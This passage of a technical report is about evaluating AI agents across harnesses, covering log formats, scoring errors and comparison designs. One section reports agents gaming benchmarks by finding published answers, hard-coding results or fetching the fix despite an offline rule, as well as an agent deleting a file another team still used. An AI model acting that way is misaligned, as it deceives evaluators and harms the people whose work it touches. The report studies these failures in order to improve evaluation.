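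People who run an open model themselves can save all of its reasoning text. With a closed model, the log may contain reasoning that the evaluator can't read. Letta's *Trajectory* (2026), which describes a format for logs from several coding harnesses, mentions encrypted reasoning blocks in the harnesses' original files.

Finally, whoever runs the model can save the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens, which show where several tokens were almost equally likely. AlphaDiana saves these probabilities when the server provides them. A log should include how many tokens it covers at each step, because uncertainty measures calculated from the probabilities depend on that number.

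Using an open model does not guarantee these advantages. An evaluator who uses one through another company's server controls neither the software that runs the model nor what that software returns.

### One model on different servers

Suppose an evaluator runs one open model through two companies' servers. The second company's old server software ignores the requested reasoning effort and always applies the medium setting. The model scores 90% on the first server and 80% on the second. If the evaluator used a different harness on each server, the 10-point gap caused by the server software would look like a difference between the harnesses.

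The version of the server software might reveal this fault. The output token counts might too, because a model that reasons less usually writes less. The names of the model and the provider would not, since both would be correct.

Companies can also differ in how they format prompts and how much they round the weights to save memory. To catch such differences, a log needs the provider and address used for each call, the exact version and precision of the weights, the version of the server software, the full request with its settings, and the date. When calls go through a service such as OpenRouter, which passes them on to other companies, the log should name the company that ran the model.

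AlphaDiana's runs with Gemma on AIME 26 took place on different dates and used different serving endpoints. Zhou and colleagues disclose this as a limitation of their time measurements, but they did not compare servers, so we don't know whether it affected the scores. They advise keeping the endpoint, harness version, tasks, scorer, sampling settings and limits the same when repeating a comparison.

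If the log of an open model's run includes token probabilities, an evaluator can also run the saved prompt and output through a trusted copy of the weights and compare the probabilities. Small differences are normal because of rounding, but large ones suggest that the server used different weights or changed the prompt. The comparison works best if the log contains the exact tokens, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

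### Log formats in 2026

Inspect's logs cover a whole run of an agent on a task set, including the configuration, the overall results, and the input, reference, output and score for each attempt. Inspect can turn a log back into a configuration file for repeating the run. But by default it saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, so an evaluator who wants to check for changes on the server during a long run has to turn on full logging.

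Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a format for logging a single trajectory. Harbor, an evaluation framework, produces ATIF files for six harnesses, including terminus-2, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code. Each step can contain a message, reasoning, tool calls, their results and token counts. The exact tokens and their probabilities are optional, so a file can pass Harbor's format checker without them, and a valid log may be incomplete.

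OpenTelemetry is a general standard for tracking what software does. It represents each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. Its still unfinished conventions for generative AI define common names for details such as the provider and the number of tokens. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release there by late August.

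The field names have also changed. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells existing tools to keep using their old version by default, so two programs may store the provider under different names. A search for only one name would then miss part of the data.

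In *AgentTrace*, AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) present a Python package, built on OpenTelemetry, that records an agent's method calls, its exchanges with the model, and its requests to outside systems such as databases. The package requires no changes to the agent's code. But it stores only summaries of the arguments and results of method calls, which may not be enough to rescore an attempt. They say the package adds little overhead but report no measurements.

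#### How far the formats are compatible

Researchers can convert between many of these formats. For example, Docent, a log analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, imports both Harbor and Inspect logs. NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* describes software that puts the same identifiers in a run's ATIF files and OpenTelemetry traces, so that readers can match them.

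Harbor can load an ATIF file from one harness into another, but the conversion may drop system messages, images and details specific to the first harness. Losing system messages is serious for a comparison, because the system prompt is part of what distinguishes one harness from another. Loading a harness's original log back into the same harness loses nothing from the conversation. Neither method restores the files in the agent's environment, which an evaluator has to save separately. The safest policy is to keep the original logs and treat converted ones as working copies.

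The way a framework collects a log can also affect the attempt itself. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Inspect connects to outside harnesses through adapters and redirected model calls, which may change the model's settings or how the harness normally runs. The paper proposes recording events inside the harness instead. Yet its own system also uses adapters to translate tools and results for each of its nine harnesses, so it should be checked for the same changes. An evaluator could do this by running some tasks with and without the logging software and comparing the requests that reach the model.

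### Storage, privacy and leaked answers

Logs that save every prompt in full can be very large because the harness resends the history at every step. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, an average attempt on the hardest SWE-bench tasks had about 8.7 million input tokens by the earlier estimate. The conversation, including the preamble, was about 153,000 tokens (16,600 + 104 × 1,308). Saving every prompt would therefore take about 57 times as much text as saving each message once.

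Inspect now stores repeated messages only once and compresses its files better. UK AISI says these changes made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, with larger reductions on longer tasks.

Cutting content is riskier. Letta measured sample sessions in tokens:

| Format | Claude Code sessions | Codex sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 951,115 | 3,919,385 |
| ATIF | 835,187 | 2,371,530 |
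| Letta, full tool results | 211,923 | 1,938,450 |
| Letta, shortened tool results | 170,934 | 727,516 |

Much of what Letta removes is duplication and records of the user interface. But shortening the tool results removes another 1.2 million tokens from the Codex sessions, and those could include the error message that explains a failure. These cuts make sense for Letta's format, which is designed for agents that review past work, but an evaluator should keep the full version.

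Logs can also expose private information. An agent that works on a company's files copies parts of them into its trajectory. AgentTrace records the addresses and headers of web requests, and headers often contain passwords or access keys. Removing these details before publication is sensible, but automatic filters can miss some. Logs of benchmark tasks run in a fresh container carry much less risk than logs of sessions with real users.

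Publishing logs can also spoil a benchmark. Each record contains the reference answer, and a future model could learn it in training or an agent could find it online. Deleting the reference answer isn't enough, because a prediction marked correct also reveals the answer. Evaluators could publish the scores and metadata for every attempt and give the trajectories only to researchers who agree not to repost them. That makes outside checks slower, but it keeps the benchmark usable for longer.

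### Missing data

AlphaDiana's token records are missing some counts for Qwen in all three harnesses on GPQA-Diamond, and for both Qwen and Gemma in OpenClaw and ZeroClaw on MMMU-Pro. Zhou and colleagues calculate the average only from attempts with a count, so it will be too low if crashed or very long attempts are more likely to lack one.

Some logging gaps are small enough to ignore. In the comparison of Gemma's tokens per correct answer on HLE-Verifiable, the team left out four tasks for every system because ZeroClaw's token counts were missing. With 587 tasks remaining, leaving out those four can't have changed any system's accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

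The gap is larger for Gemma in OpenClaw on MMMU-Pro, where the resource data cover 1,570 attempts, compared with 1,730 for the other systems. If the 160 missing attempts used five times as many tokens as the rest, the true average would be 37% higher than the recorded one. The missing attempts may have been ordinary, but we can't tell from the averages alone. Logs should therefore mark missing counts as missing instead of entering zero, and published averages should come with the number of attempts they include.

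## What do trajectories show that scores hide?

A score counts a success the same way whether the agent solved the task or found the answer online. It also can't show whether the agent or the evaluation software caused a failure. The trajectory often can, but with thousands of long attempts to read, researchers leave most of the reading to another model.

### Passes without a solution

Kapoor and colleagues inspected logs of 1,634 attempts on three benchmarks from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They used Docent, which uses language models to search trajectories for behaviour that a person has described. On AssistantBench, which sets questions that need web research, in eight cases an agent found the benchmark's published answers instead of doing the research. On two sets of scientific programming tasks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

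The logs also showed that some failures were much worse than others. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card number both score zero. In simulated flight bookings, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card. Other failures came from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank if agents couldn't find the answer, but the harness required an answer with a marker. Some models therefore returned an explanation, which counted as a wrong answer.

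Liu and Han found shortcuts on a much larger scale in their early runs with web access. The tool calls showed that DeepSeek and Qwen models had retrieved the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). In all but two of those, the agent then edited a file. Attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. The gap may understate how much the fix helped, since agents probably looked for it more often on hard tasks.

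Claude models retrieved the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so a comparison of models would partly have measured how readily each one looks up answers. The same problem could affect a comparison of harnesses if one made web searches easier. Liu and Han discarded all these results and enforced the offline rule through the network instead of the prompt.

Cheating rates still differ widely between models. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker calculates the share of runs with cheating in each of 25 scenarios, then averages those shares. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another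 team was still using.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario, but the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 must involve at least eleven scenarios.

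The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, and that only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. Checking the logs is especially important for open agents because many harness comparisons include Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi models.

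The rates also depend on the tasks and on what counts as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant any shortcut that went beyond the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of its 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of its 475.

### Four errors in the evaluation software

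Logs can also reveal faults in the software that runs and scores agents. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and τ²-bench, using only their published records. Liu replayed the logged actions through the benchmarks' own code and recalculated the results, without running any agents or calling any models. Liu found four errors, each of which had produced believable numbers with no warning in the scores.

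#### Attempts that nobody scored

TAU-bench Airline tests agents on changing flight bookings for a simulated customer. Its scorer runs only when the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a closing signal. The leaderboard's Generalist harness often sent a last message and quit without triggering either, so the scorer ran on only 51% of its attempts, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, a harness written for this benchmark. The leaderboard recorded the unscored attempts as failures.

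On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the Generalist harness trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points across nine models. When Liu scored the missing attempts, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the overall gap. With o4-mini, for example, it rose from 18% to 38%, close to Tool-Calling's 41%. The Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, down from eight, but mostly by small margins. Scoring the missing attempts also reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among the 27 runs in these two harnesses.

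Most of the gain came from tasks where the agent only had to look something up. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. The tie therefore depends partly on a lenient rule, but the rule is the same for both harnesses. Accuracy on tasks that required a change to the database rose from 28% to 33%, which is stronger evidence. Liu found 23 attempts that made the required change but received no credit.

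The missing scores probably also affected later research. Hardy and colleagues used this leaderboard to estimate how much harness effects vary between models, and the correction was much larger for some models than for others.

#### Costs counted twice

When an agent called a model, two layers of software could both log the call, and the leaderboard added the two entries together. The token count was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, depending on the harness and the model's provider. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99.

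Doubling only some of the costs changes which agents look like good value, whereas doubling all of them would not. *Just a Wrapper?* took its costs from this leaderboard, so its estimate that a specialised harness can be a hundred times cheaper may be wrong. If the doubling affected only one side of that comparison, the true factor would be about 50 or 200.

#### The scorer's actions in the agent's log

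The TAU-bench scorer works out the correct final state by carrying out the reference solution in the same environment object the agent used. That object added the scorer's steps to its list of the agent's actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the complete correct sequence appeared. Someone who studied these records, or trained a model on them, would partly be learning from the scorer's steps rather than the agent's.

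#### New scorers, old attempts

When τ²-bench's scorer changes, people can rescore saved attempts with the new version. In the banking tasks, the maintainers announced a fix that was correct but still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the airline tasks, a release changed the criteria for 14 of 50 without warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. Rescoring four older files of saved attempts changed 77 of 800 results and reversed the order of two models.

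The worst fault occurred in rescoring the telecom tasks. The rescoring program misidentified the type of attempt in four files and rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The program printed warnings about individual tool calls but still produced a final score.

#### The response

In the first audit, Liu looked for the scorer's actions only at the end of each record and missed 73 attempts where they were in the middle, but later published a correction. In a check of the final method, rerunning the scorer on all 1,951 attempts classified as scored reproduced every recorded result.

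Liu reported the first three errors to the leaderboard's maintainers on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks, they had reproduced all three and added notes to the site. The notes say that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the scorer's actions from the records. By 3 November, the scores, costs and archives were unchanged, and the τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report about rescoring.

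Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that the scorer checked. A table entry of "30% correct, 51% scored" would have shown readers immediately that the scorer had checked only about half of the Generalist's attempts.

### Sorting failures by type

Many wrong answers involve neither cheating nor faulty evaluation software. To find out what went wrong, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read 2,857 incorrect attempts from AlphaDiana, along with the question, reference answer and scorer's verdict for each. The model decided which of 17 labels applied to each attempt and had to cite the part of the record that supported each label it chose.

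| Family | Labels |
|---|---|
| Task and setup | Broke an explicit requirement; lacked a suitable tool or interface |
| Reasoning and control | Reasoning error; acted against its own plan; drifted off the task; repeated itself without progress; stopped too early |
| Tools and evidence | Chose the wrong tool or skipped a required one; tool call failed; misread or ignored a result; relied on poor evidence; failed to fix a known problem |
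| Checking and answering | Skipped a necessary check; made a faulty check; lost or misformatted the answer |
| Resources and operation | Ran out of budget; software or server fault |

GPT-5.6 Sol labeled a reasoning error in 83.2% of the attempts, repetition in 67.1% and a faulty check in 57.5%. An attempt could have several labels.

These rates cover only wrong attempts, so they can rise when an agent improves. Suppose 50 of an agent's 100 failures involve repetition. If a better harness turns 25 of the other failures into successes, the repetition rate rises from 50% to 67% (50 of 75), even though the agent repeats itself no more often than before.

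### When pooled figures mislead

On HLE-Verifiable, the repetition rates for OpenCode and ZeroClaw look almost the same when the three models are combined, but OpenCode's rate is clearly lower within each model.

| Model | OpenCode | ZeroClaw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 15 of 79 (19.0%) | 31 of 93 (33.3%) | 14.3 points |
| Kimi | 12 of 74 (16.2%) | 19 of 78 (24.4%) | 8.1 points |
| Qwen | 66 of 100 (66.0%) | 36 of 47 (76.6%) | 10.6 points |
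| All three | 93 of 253 (36.8%) | 86 of 218 (39.4%) | 2.7 points |

Qwen repeats itself far more than the other models, and accounts for 40% of the OpenCode attempts but only 22% of the ZeroClaw attempts. This raises OpenCode's combined repetition rate and hides most of the gap between the harnesses. If each model counts equally, the rates are 33.7% for OpenCode and 44.8% for ZeroClaw, a gap of 11 points. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the attempts are independent. With a more uneven mix of models, the combined rates could have ranked the harnesses in the wrong order.

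One very long attempt can distort the figures in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify each step in 2,751 attempts by its function, such as planning, reasoning, using a tool or checking a result. In Gemma's wrong attempts with ZeroClaw on HLE-Verifiable, 61.0% of all steps were tool use, but all of those tool-use steps came from one attempt out of 75. Averaging the share of tool use in each attempt instead gives 1.3%.

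Checking followed the same pattern in Kimi's wrong attempts with ZeroClaw. Checks made up 26.7% of all steps but only 3.4% when each attempt counted equally, because one attempt contained 211 of the 217 checks. The pooled share shows where the agent's activity went overall, but the equal-weight average better describes a typical attempt.

### Low entropy and wrong answers

Token probabilities offer another way to analyse an attempt. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Logs usually contain only the K most likely tokens, so Zhou and colleagues rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 before calculating the entropy:

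qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + p_K)

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q_K ln q_K)

Here are three invented examples with K = 3.

| Recorded probabilities | Rescaled | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.9, 0.075, 0.025 | 0.38 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 0.45, 0.0375, 0.0125 | 0.9, 0.075, 0.025 | 0.38 |

Entropy is low when one of the three tokens is much more likely than the others, and approaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are about equally likely. The top and bottom rows have the same entropy, although in the bottom row the log omits tokens that hold half the probability. The measure can therefore make a model look more certain than it was.

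Zhou and colleagues found that entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong, so low entropy doesn't mean that an answer is probably right. This makes sense because entropy describes how predictable the next token is, given the context. If a faulty program returns 131, the model can assign a probability near 1 to writing 131 next.

Some long wrong attempts in Direct mode and OpenCode also had low average entropy, perhaps because repetitive text is easy to predict. But in ZeroClaw, Gemma's wrong attempts on MMMU-Pro had higher average entropy than its correct ones. An entropy threshold that caught wrong answers in one harness could therefore flag correct ones in another.

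### How far to trust automatic labels

To test the error labels, Zhou and colleagues had two people label a sample of failed trajectories. They kept 42 trajectories after removing those with disputed outcomes or other problems, which gave 714 yes-or-no decisions (42 × 17).

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 86.8% | 0.472 |
| Between GPT-5.6 Sol and a person, on average | 88.0% | 0.538 |

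Agreement of 88% sounds high, but most labels don't apply to most attempts, so two raters will often agree on "no" by chance. Suppose two people each assign a label at random to 10% of attempts. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. The random raters have a kappa of 0 despite their 82% agreement. For the two people in the study, the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 75%, so

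κ = (0.868 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.47

The two people who marked errors agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, by a little less than half of the possible margin. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well, but this is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the people disagreed so much themselves. It found 75% of the errors that one person had marked and only 55% of those the other had marked.

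The labels are good enough to show that reasoning errors are much more common than server faults. Small differences between harnesses are less reliable. If the labeling model misses repetition more often in one harness's logs, that harness will appear to produce less repetition, just as a biased scorer can create a false difference in accuracy. A sample of 42 trajectories is too small to rule this out.

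The labels for individual steps have a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same label as most human raters on 50 of 55 passages, or 90.9%. The test had 60 passages, but this figure excludes the five without a majority label. On average, two human raters chose the same label only 63.2% of the time.

### Checking one answer, or scoring the whole process

Checking a single answer requires the relevant evidence more than a list of error labels. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 trajectories of web agents and found that 25% of the steps were needed to check how the agent had reached its answer. The rest were mostly page loads, dead ends and failed actions.

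Their system uses a language model to select the pages an answer relied on, then reopens them with the same searches and filters. A user can then see, for example, that the agent looked for the cheapest student flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The system found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant. It may still leave out the page where the agent made its mistake.

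HANSEL saved time in a test with 14 people. Those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with ordinary source links. Participants could see the full list of steps in both cases. They got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that HANSEL helps people catch more errors.

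Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead score the whole trajectory of a research agent. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores

U = E^a × C^b

where E measures efficiency and C measures how well the evidence supports the answer and how quickly the agent recovers from misleading sources. The weights a and b determine how much each part counts. If both weights are 0.5, an agent with E = 0.9 and C = 0.1 scores 0.3, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5. Efficient work therefore can't make up for an answer with almost no support.

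This separates good successes from lucky ones but doesn't distinguish between failures, which all score zero. The efficiency measure also bases progress on how closely the text an agent finds resembles the reference answer, so a useful step that rules out a wrong answer may get no credit.

### What a log can't prove

Logs are good for finding possible causes but rarely prove them. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may well help, but the correlation could also arise because agents find it easier to check their work on easy tasks. Finding out requires an experiment that changes only whether the agent checks. When Liu and Han tested a remedy for OpenCode's cut-off responses based on the logs, it made no clear difference.

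A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of how it reached an answer, because the reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve this. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

Logged actions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model's account of them. If the log contains a request for the published fix and the page that came back, the agent retrieved the fix, whatever the model later wrote. But some of the 312 attempts that retrieved a fix would probably have passed without it, and the logs can't show which ones.

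## Should models be compared in one shared harness or each in its best?

An evaluator comparing two models on agent tasks has to run each in some harness. There are three ways to do this, and each measures something different.

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All models in one shared harness | Which model does better in this harness? |
| Each model in its developer's harness, or in the best one found for it | Which complete agent does better? |
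| Every model in every harness (a grid) | Does the gap between the models depend on the harness? |

### One harness for all models

With a shared harness, a gap between two models can't come from one of them having better tools or a better prompt. This design also needs the fewest runs, with only one set per model. In *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025), a newsletter article that gives its writers' own views, Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that AI can do. It advises against customising the harness for each model, because the evaluator may end up fitting it to the test.

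mini-SWE-agent is a sensible choice because it has few unfamiliar tool names or formats for a model to get wrong. But no harness is neutral. According to *Finding the Right Fit*, Kimi K3 avoided the faulty edit calls it had made in OpenHands when it ran in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. On Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi solved 7 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and 18 in openJiuwen. Someone who tested only in OpenHands would have counted the whole loss against the model.

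*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts per task. OpenCode was the best single harness. Averaged over the benchmarks, each model's score in OpenCode was 87–89% of its score in the best harness for each benchmark, with no credit for attempts that ended abnormally. But on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, MiniMax M3 scored 21% in OpenCode and 87% in Codex. The harness that is best on average can therefore greatly understate what a model can do on one kind of task.

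### Each model in its best harness

Developers build harnesses around their own models, so a shared harness may understate what a model can do. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a low score could be falsely reassuring.

METR tested this in February 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses its own two harnesses, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks. Each model had the same token budget per attempt in both of its harnesses, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5.

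METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, but Triframe's lead was not significant. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the scorer had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result.

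The test suggests that METR's simple harnesses don't badly understate these two models' abilities, although it could have missed a moderate difference. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for its model. The products were also at a disadvantage because their developers designed them for work with a person. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist.

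Newer open models don't reliably do best in their developers' harnesses either. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in their developers' harnesses and in simple ones, three times each. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model and its own harness | DeepSWE, own | DeepSWE, mini-SWE-agent | Terminal-Bench 2.1, own | Terminal-Bench 2.1, terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
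| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Qwen Code | 55.8 | 65.5 | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, ZCode | 60.2 | 63.4 | 82.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 70.8 | 73.2 | 89.9 | 84.3 |

All three did worse in their own harness on DeepSWE and better on Terminal-Bench. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which has models improve harnesses, found that the developer's harness beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20.

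Evaluators therefore have to find the best harness for a model by testing. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, and a model tried in six harnesses has an advantage over one tried in two. Evaluators can avoid both problems by trying the same harnesses with every model, choosing each model's harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. When Yao and colleagues did this, choosing a harness for each model raised the share of tasks with full credit by less than 3 points.

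### Is it artificial to separate the model from the harness?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a ranking of models has to isolate what the model contributes. For deployment, they accept the objection that people use whole agents, so a score for the model alone describes something nobody will use. Isolating the model's contribution is also useful in practice, because a company with a working agent often replaces the model and keeps the harness, and it needs to know what that change will do.

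The objection is stronger when the best harness depends on the use. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, added a final check to agents that handle simulated customer service for a shop. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 right ones. It ran after the work was done, so it couldn't raise the success rate, and a benchmark that measures only success would show no benefit. A shop that loses a lot of money on each wrong result would still want it. For that shop, a test of complete agents on its own tasks, with a price on each kind of mistake, is more useful than any ranking of models.

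Testing every model in every harness can support both comparisons. Each score belongs to a complete agent, and together the scores show whether one model leads in every harness. If one does, the claim that it is the better model applies beyond a single harness. The main objection is the expense of testing so many agents, since five models in four harnesses make 20.

### When the ranking reverses

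The most striking reversal in *Finding the Right Fit* is on Terminal-Bench 4. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 63, in one counted run per agent.

| | OpenHands | openJiuwen | DeepSeek Harness | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 26 | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 34 | 33 | 38 |
| Claude's lead | +5 | −8 | −11 | −19 |

Claude's lead of five tasks in OpenHands is weak evidence. If we treat the results as independent, two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. A lead as large as GPT's 19 tasks in Pi would arise less than once in a thousand times. The gap between the models changes by 24 tasks between the two harnesses. A change that large would arise by chance about once in 500 times, but this one is the largest of 60 such comparisons on this benchmark, and up to a ninth of such studies would produce at least one that large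 by chance. The harness probably affects the gap between these models, but the results don't establish that Claude is the better model in any of the four harnesses.

*When Agents Fail* reports a similar case with more attempts. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 65 of 180 attempts in Codex and MiniMax M3 in 55. In OpenCode, DeepSeek succeeded in 58 and MiniMax in 113. MiniMax's lead in OpenCode is far too large to be chance, but DeepSeek's lead in Codex could easily be chance.

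Reversals are common even when one model is better and the harness doesn't affect the gap. Suppose model A is truly 2 points better than model B on 300 tasks in both harnesses. At the 13% rerun flip rate that Liu and Han found on hard tasks, B will score higher about 17% of the time when each model is run once. Two such comparisons, one in each harness, will then have different leaders 28% of the time (2 × 0.83 × 0.17).

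### Harnesses tuned on the benchmark

A harness can also favour a model because someone developed it with that model on the benchmark's own tasks. Several systems now automate this development. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code read the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and wrote new ones, typically about 60 in a search. On Terminal-Bench 2, the best new harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two harnesses the search started from.

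Lee and colleagues disclose that they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small to split and that other teams also tune on it. They also checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, which would catch a stored answer but not a general rule that happens to suit these 89 tasks. The gain is also small, about one and a half tasks.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from a harness with a single shell tool. Over ten rounds, an agent diagnosed failures, edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix, and the system reversed edits that didn't work. This automated search raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

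Choosing the best of ten rounds inflates that gain. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 2.5 points for two attempts at each of 89 tasks. With that much variation, the highest-scoring of ten equally good harnesses would score about 4 points above their average by luck alone. The harnesses were probably not equally good, but some of the 7.3-point gain may well disappear in a rerun.

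#### Unseen tasks and other models

On SWE-bench Verified, the same harness raised GPT-5.4's score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks in 500, though it used 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues also tried it with three models from other developers, which gained 5.1 to 10.1 points, and they take this as a sign that the harness contains general engineering experience. But these tests used the same 89 tasks, and a harness that contains lessons about those tasks could help any model solve them. The results show that the gain isn't limited to GPT-5.4, but they don't show whether it would hold on new work.

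Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested harness evolution on tasks kept out of the search and found an average gain of zero across three models. On the full benchmark, making five attempts and having the model pick one raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the evolved harness scored 67.4%. Evolving the harness did help in long games, where an agent gets frequent feedback and has to learn unfamiliar rules.

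Xia and colleagues explain why tuning can backfire with a strong model. If the original harness succeeds on a share p of tasks, and the new one recovers a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes, then

change in score = (1 − p)r − pq

They reproduced Meta-Harness on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and tested the tuned harness on DeepSWE, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 73.2%. With the tuned harness, the model solved about 47% of the tasks it had previously failed but failed about 23% of those it had previously solved, so its score fell by 4.1 points. Some of these changes would also have happened in a rerun, but those should roughly cancel out.

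Their own method, TransHarness, keeps only interventions that don't depend on the solution to one task. It gained 3.2 points in the same test, and scores rose in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that they tried, which would be very unlikely if the method did nothing. But the DeepSWE score fell with only 25 or 50 source tasks instead of 100.

Other results on unseen tasks are also positive. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.4, then froze it and ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On tasks not used in the tuning, Claude scored 73.6%, up from 70.2% with a harness that had only a command line. *Raven* (2026) cites another study in which Qwen3.6-27B improved on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues tuned a harness to retrieve solved examples. It raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models,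 four of which were not used in the tuning. An ordinary keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

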